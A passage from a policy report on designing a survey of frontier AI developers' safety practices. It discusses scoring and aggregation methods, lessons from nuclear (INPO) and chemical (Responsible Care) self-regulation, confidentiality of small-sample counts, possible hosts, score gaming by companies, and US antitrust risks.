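| Safety frameworks | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) |
| Existential safety | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Information sharing | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| Sum | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Average of the letters | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Published score | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Alibaba Cloud has better letter grades than Z.ai but a lower published score. Both results can be correct because the letters seem to round down. xAI received an F for an overall score of 0.65, which is much closer to a D- (0.7) than to zero. An F can therefore cover any score from 0 to just under 0.7, and Z.ai has three of them. If every letter rounds down, Z.ai's letters fit any overall score from 0.57 to about 1.07, and Alibaba Cloud's fit any score from 0.68 to about 1.12.

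The same recalculation lowers all nine companies' scores by between 0.06 and 0.31 points. The institute's report grades OpenAI's borderline score of 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to support a ranking. If all seven experts graded all six domains, one expert changing a single grade from D- to F would lower a company's overall score by 0.7 / (7 × 6), or about 0.017, which is enough to reverse the two companies' order. The effect would be larger if fewer experts graded that domain. No plausible rounding or change of mind by one expert could remove Anthropic's lead of more than two points over Mistral.

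Sorting companies into groups is often less misleading than ranking them. Wan and colleagues divided their 13 companies into three groups with average scores of 78, 36 and 15. A company near a boundary may still be in the wrong group, but readers are less likely to treat a one-point difference as important.

### A single score, a profile or the full table

A single score is easy to remember and to put in a headline, but it is most misleading when companies are good at different things. In the next table, "testing and response" covers testing for dangerous capabilities, paying outsiders and rehearsing a withdrawal. "Security and oversight" covers the other three activities.

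| Developer | Testing and response | Security and oversight | Simple average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 67% | 58% |
| B | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 67% | 58% |
| C | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 50% | 47% |
| D | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 33% | 0% |
| E | 0 to 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 33% to 50% | 0% to 47% |

A simple average lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two shares, penalises imbalance. A company with two out of three in both areas would score 67% on either measure, while A and B drop to 58% on the geometric mean. But the penalty becomes extreme when an area has no observed activities. D gets zero despite doing two useful things, and E's score depends almost entirely on a single unknown answer.

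da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, compared 17 ways of combining indicators on data for ten invented countries. Most methods produced similar rankings, and the differences mainly affected countries with unbalanced profiles. No method met all seven of the conditions they had set. A UN expert group working on the same problem published a set of separate indicators instead of one index.

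Listing the results by practice area, as in the second and third columns, makes the contrast between A and B obvious. But it can also exaggerate small differences, because in an area with three activities, one judgement changes a company's score for that area by 33 percentage points. As with FakeFirm's scorecard, a total for each area also doesn't show which activities are missing. C and A both have one of three in security and oversight, but they have different ones.

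The full table of activities loses the least information and is the best choice for a company deciding what to do next, or for a regulator interested in one practice. But it is long, with 600 entries for 60 activities at ten companies. Readers in a hurry will probably count the ones, which weights every activity equally even though nobody decided that it should. A company's marketing department can also pick out the few rows where the company does better than its rivals.

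## Who should run the survey and what should be published

The full table of activities is the most informative result, but publishing it with companies' names could make the evidence behind it harder to get. An engineer who would tell an assessor in confidence that the last withdrawal drill went badly may say less if journalists will read about it. But if the results stay private, customers and campaigners can't put pressure on a company that does little.

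The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire shows that companies will admit some weaknesses even in public. But four of the nine companies didn't reply, and nobody knows what the other five would have added in private. Two older hazardous industries, nuclear power and chemicals, provide more evidence.

### Confidential inspections of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates how safely its members run their plants, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes this as self-regulation through peer review. The operators oversee INPO but also gave it the authority to press individual members to change.

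The public can't read INPO's reports, which draw on candid comments from plant employees. A campaign group sued the regulator for copies. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (D.D.C. 1990), the trial court considered whether publication would lower the quality of the reports the regulator received. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the appeals court let the regulator withhold the reports because INPO supplied them voluntarily and would not normally release them. Neither court could measure how much less employees would have said if they had expected publication.

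In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, Rees considers the organization a surprising success. But all the operators belonged, so members can't be compared with non-members. Government regulation also changed after the accident and may explain some of the success.

INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that INPO had no legal authority over the operators. But the regulator could read its evaluations, and King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice chose to reveal an assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A bad report could therefore have serious consequences even though the public never saw it.

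GAO found that the regulator sometimes didn't issue a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. Operators still received the warning, but the public didn't, because INPO's alerts were secret.

AI developers would find the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) hard to copy. Nuclear operators mostly served separate regions with similar technology, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, and no American agency inspects them routinely.

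### What Responsible Care achieved

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without such a regulator behind it. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, which required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices, about as many as the first BSIMM list contained.

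Each company scored its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first, no outsider had to check the scores. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product. They counted plants that emitted more than predicted as dirtier than their peers. They then combined the plants' results into company scores and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

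Members started out dirtier than non-members and then improved more slowly. But the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That version of the analysis relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990, of which there were few. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and only weak evidence that it slowed it.

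Later research found a larger effect in the same direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants owned by non-members. The researchers tried to account for companies choosing whether to join.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, or roughly 15% from the same starting point. Membership seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, perhaps because accidents injure a company's own workers and stop its production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a survey of AI developers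 might do more for the security of model weights, which companies want to protect anyway, than for precautions that mainly benefit the public.

King and Lenox suspected that the programme needed well-informed outsiders to check its members. The industry made outside certification compulsory from 2005, so researchers could test this. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. These studies can't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that better evidence changes little if nobody acts on it.

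The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. An AI survey could have the same effect if developers could advertise that they took part while keeping their results private.

### Why "8 of 9" can expose a company

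BSIMM avoids this choice by publishing only how many firms do each activity. These counts reveal very little about any one firm when the survey covers 120, but they can reveal a lot when it covers only nine.

Suppose every company but one requires two people to approve any copying of model weights, and about three-quarters of the companies have truthfully said in public that they do.

| | 9 developers | 120 firms |
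|---|---|---|
| Published count | 8 of 9 | 119 of 120 |
| Companies that have already said they do it | 7 | 93 |
| Companies that might be the exception | 2 | 27 |
| An outsider's chance of guessing the exception | 50% | about 4% |
| The same chance for a company that does it but hasn't said so | 100% | about 4% |

In the smaller survey, the eighth company knows that it requires two approvals, so it can work out that the ninth doesn't. A journalist could learn the same thing by phoning both, because the eighth has good reason to confirm that it has the rule, and the ninth's silence would reveal that it doesn't. In the larger survey, 26 firms would have to respond before the last one could be identified.

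A unanimous count by itself reveals every company's answer. If each company independently has an 80% chance of following a practice, the chance that all nine follow it is about 13%. With 120 companies, the chance is practically zero.

Breaking the counts down further makes the problem worse. BSIMM9 gave no separate counts for industries with fewer than ten firms. If a survey of nine developers applied the same minimum, it couldn't publish even its overall counts, let alone separate ones for Chinese companies or developers of open-weight models.

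The consequences can go beyond embarrassment, because a company without a second approval for copying its weights is an attractive target for thieves.

The survey could publish ranges such as 0 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 instead of exact counts. In the example, readers would see "7 to 9", and the eighth company couldn't tell whether the ninth had the rule. But readers wouldn't notice if one of the eight companies dropped the rule. The survey team could limit this loss by using ranges only for activities where knowing that a particular company doesn't do them would help an attacker, and asking companies to agree to exact counts for the rest.

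### Who could be the host

The organisation that runs the survey has to persuade companies to let it in and outsiders to believe the results.

| Host | Why companies might cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of safety services | They are its customers and receive useful advice | It can't afford to offend any of about ten customers |
| Industry body | They control it | They control it |
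| Non-profit | It has nothing to sell them | It may campaign on the same issues, or depend on their goodwill |
| Academic group | It has a reputation for openness about methods | Projects often end when a grant runs out or a researcher leaves |
| Government institute | It can handle secrets and may already test their models | They may fear penalties, and a new government can change its purpose |

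BSIMM shows that a vendor can run a survey for many years. But BSIMM has more than a hundred participants, so losing one hardly matters. A vendor with ten customers who each paid the same amount would lose a tenth of its income if one of them left over an unwelcome score.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, could probably start a survey faster than anyone else. But Responsible Care is a reason not to leave it in charge, because a trade association has to protect the reputations of the members it assesses. King and Lenox add that antitrust rules often limit how far an association can punish members for breaking a collective agreement.

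Among non-profits, the Future of Life Institute already has the data and some relationships with the companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, which had shown little or no interest at first. This is encouraging if true, but he was talking about his own organisation's work. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, and a company that opposes those limits may not want to show it confidential records.

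A government institute running the survey would have to tell companies whether outsiders could obtain their answers. The INPO ruling protected reports that their owner had supplied voluntarily. *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (Department of Justice, 1993) explains that the court set one standard for information given to the government voluntarily and another for information the government required. Answers to a compulsory survey might therefore have had less protection than answers to a voluntary one. The guidance is more than 30 years old, so a host today would need new legal advice. American companies and Alibaba Cloud are also unlikely to trust the same government.

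The best host is probably a new non-profit or university centre that runs only this survey. Several funders could commit money for at least five years, so that no single company or donor could end the survey after a bad result. Companies could advise on whether an activity's wording made sense, but they should have no vote on scores or publication. A new organisation would be slow to set up and would have to earn the access that existing ones already have.

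### Easy points and low standards

Any organization that runs the survey would have to deal with companies that try to improve their scores with as little work as possible. A developer might write five new rules and name a manager for each in a few weeks, while a system for monitoring its AI agents takes a team a year to build. If the score simply counted practices, the developer would earn five points for the rules and one for the monitoring system.

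Responsible Care had this problem because it specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste either by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Precise tests for each activity help, as does not publishing totals, but a company can still neglect useful work that isn't on the list.

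A survey can also make a low standard look respectable. If only two of nine developers assess risk before using a model internally, the other seven can tell their boards they're in line with the industry. King and Lenox describe how membership of a self-regulation scheme can become a "smoke screen". After an accident, a company could argue that it wasn't negligent because it had followed common practice. The survey team can state in every edition that a common practice isn't necessarily sufficient, but it can't control how companies' lawyers use the figures.

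Comparing companies only with each other is even more misleading when they all weaken their commitments at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

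Suppose all four companies once had a written rule to stop regardless of what their rivals did, and none has one now. Each company would match its peers both before and after the change, so comparing it with the average would not reveal the change. The adoption rate would show a fall from 4 of 4 to 0 of 4.

The institute's overall grades hardly reflect the retreat, even though the reviewers are supposed to grade against absolute standards. Of the four companies, only OpenAI got a lower grade than in the previous edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades, and Meta rose from D to D+. Improvements in other areas may have made up for the weaker pledges, or the reviewers may have given the pledges little weight.

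A company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, which is a serious argument for making a pause conditional. But the institute notes that the companies' recent support for a joint pause leaves open what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide. A survey could have one item for a rule to stop regardless of competitors and another for a rule to stop if they do too. This would show readers exactly what had changed, and the survey wouldn't have to settle whether the change was wise.

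This works only if the items stay the same between editions. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two. A practice survey could keep about 20 of its 60 activities unchanged for five editions and revise the others freely.

Fixed items become outdated, and in AI this could happen within a year or two. Companies may drop an activity because they have found something better, and the survey would then record progress as decline. Companies can also prepare for questions they know are coming. When the team has to change an item, it should score both the old and new wording for one edition. For ten items at ten companies, that means 100 extra judgements, and some interview time will go on outdated questions.

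### What competitors may tell each other

Agreements between competitors attract scrutiny under American antitrust law because companies can use them to fix prices or avoid competing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this scrutiny may deter developers from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when these are clearly beneficial.

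The risk became concrete in September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and leaders of the other three companies agreed.

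The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. A survey that records what each company has already chosen to do is less open to that objection. For example, it might report that six of nine developers waited at least 30 days between final tests and release. If the nine then met and promised to wait 30 days, they would be making the kind of agreement the plaintiffs attack.

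Some companies may still be nervous because the complaint also cites a public statement that senior employees signed in July. Their lawyers might advise against any joint safety project, however harmless.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The administration doesn't seem keen either, judging by Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

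Many antitrust specialists think an exemption is unnecessary. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of experts how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies, though at least one was open to an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restricted competition. Another warned against letting agencies trade competition off against safety, partly because the Supreme Court may already have ruled that out.

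The panel considered agreements to hold back products, which raise a harder question than a survey does. If most of its members think existing law can handle even those agreements, an exchange of past safety practices should be easier to defend. Miller also thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

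But companies have little official guidance. According to the Mercatus Center, the agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and, in February 2026, asked for comments on new ones. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), several experts asked for the return of "safe harbours", which are descriptions of conduct the agencies won't normally challenge.

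A host can reduce the risk without waiting for them. It should ask only about past conduct and leave out prices, release dates and plans for computing power. Companies should send their answers to the host and never to each other, and everyone should see the published results at the same time. Before the first edition, the host could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed activity. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended these letters, although one doubted that today's agencies would handle them well. A letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and other countries have their own competition laws.

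### Three workable arrangements

A private survey would be the easiest to start. An independent non-profit would assess the companies, give each one its scorecard, and publish adoption rates as ranges and the names of the participants. Employees could speak fairly freely, and companies could learn where they lag. But the public couldn't tell the most careful developer from the least careful, and the chemical industry's experience suggests that private embarrassment may not be enough to make the laggards improve. Letting a government institute read the scorecards would add some pressure, as it did for INPO, but would probably make some companies less open.

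In a split survey, the host would publish each company's result by name for the 20 or so fixed activities and keep the rest private. The published results could cover risk assessments before internal use and the rule on pausing, while details of how companies protect their weights would stay confidential. A company that refused to take part would appear in the table with a row of question marks. Companies would be somewhat less candid about the activities that matter most to the public, and would probably put more effort into those 20 than into the other 40. The survey might also lose a participant or two.

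A law could make the survey compulsory, so that companies couldn't decline. It could require developers to admit assessors from a government institute, which would publish results for each developer by name after, say, six months, leaving time to fix dangerous weaknesses. But employees would be more guarded if their answers could lead to a penalty. The law also might not apply to developers in other countries, and a later government could repeal it.

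The split survey looks like the best of the three for now. Outsiders can already read several scorecards based on public documents, so a private survey would add little for them, and a law requiring companies to take part could take years to pass. If too few companies accept the split survey, the host could start with a private one and begin naming companies in the third edition. The host should get their written agreement to this before the first assessment, because a company that has seen its own poor scorecard will have much less reason to sign.
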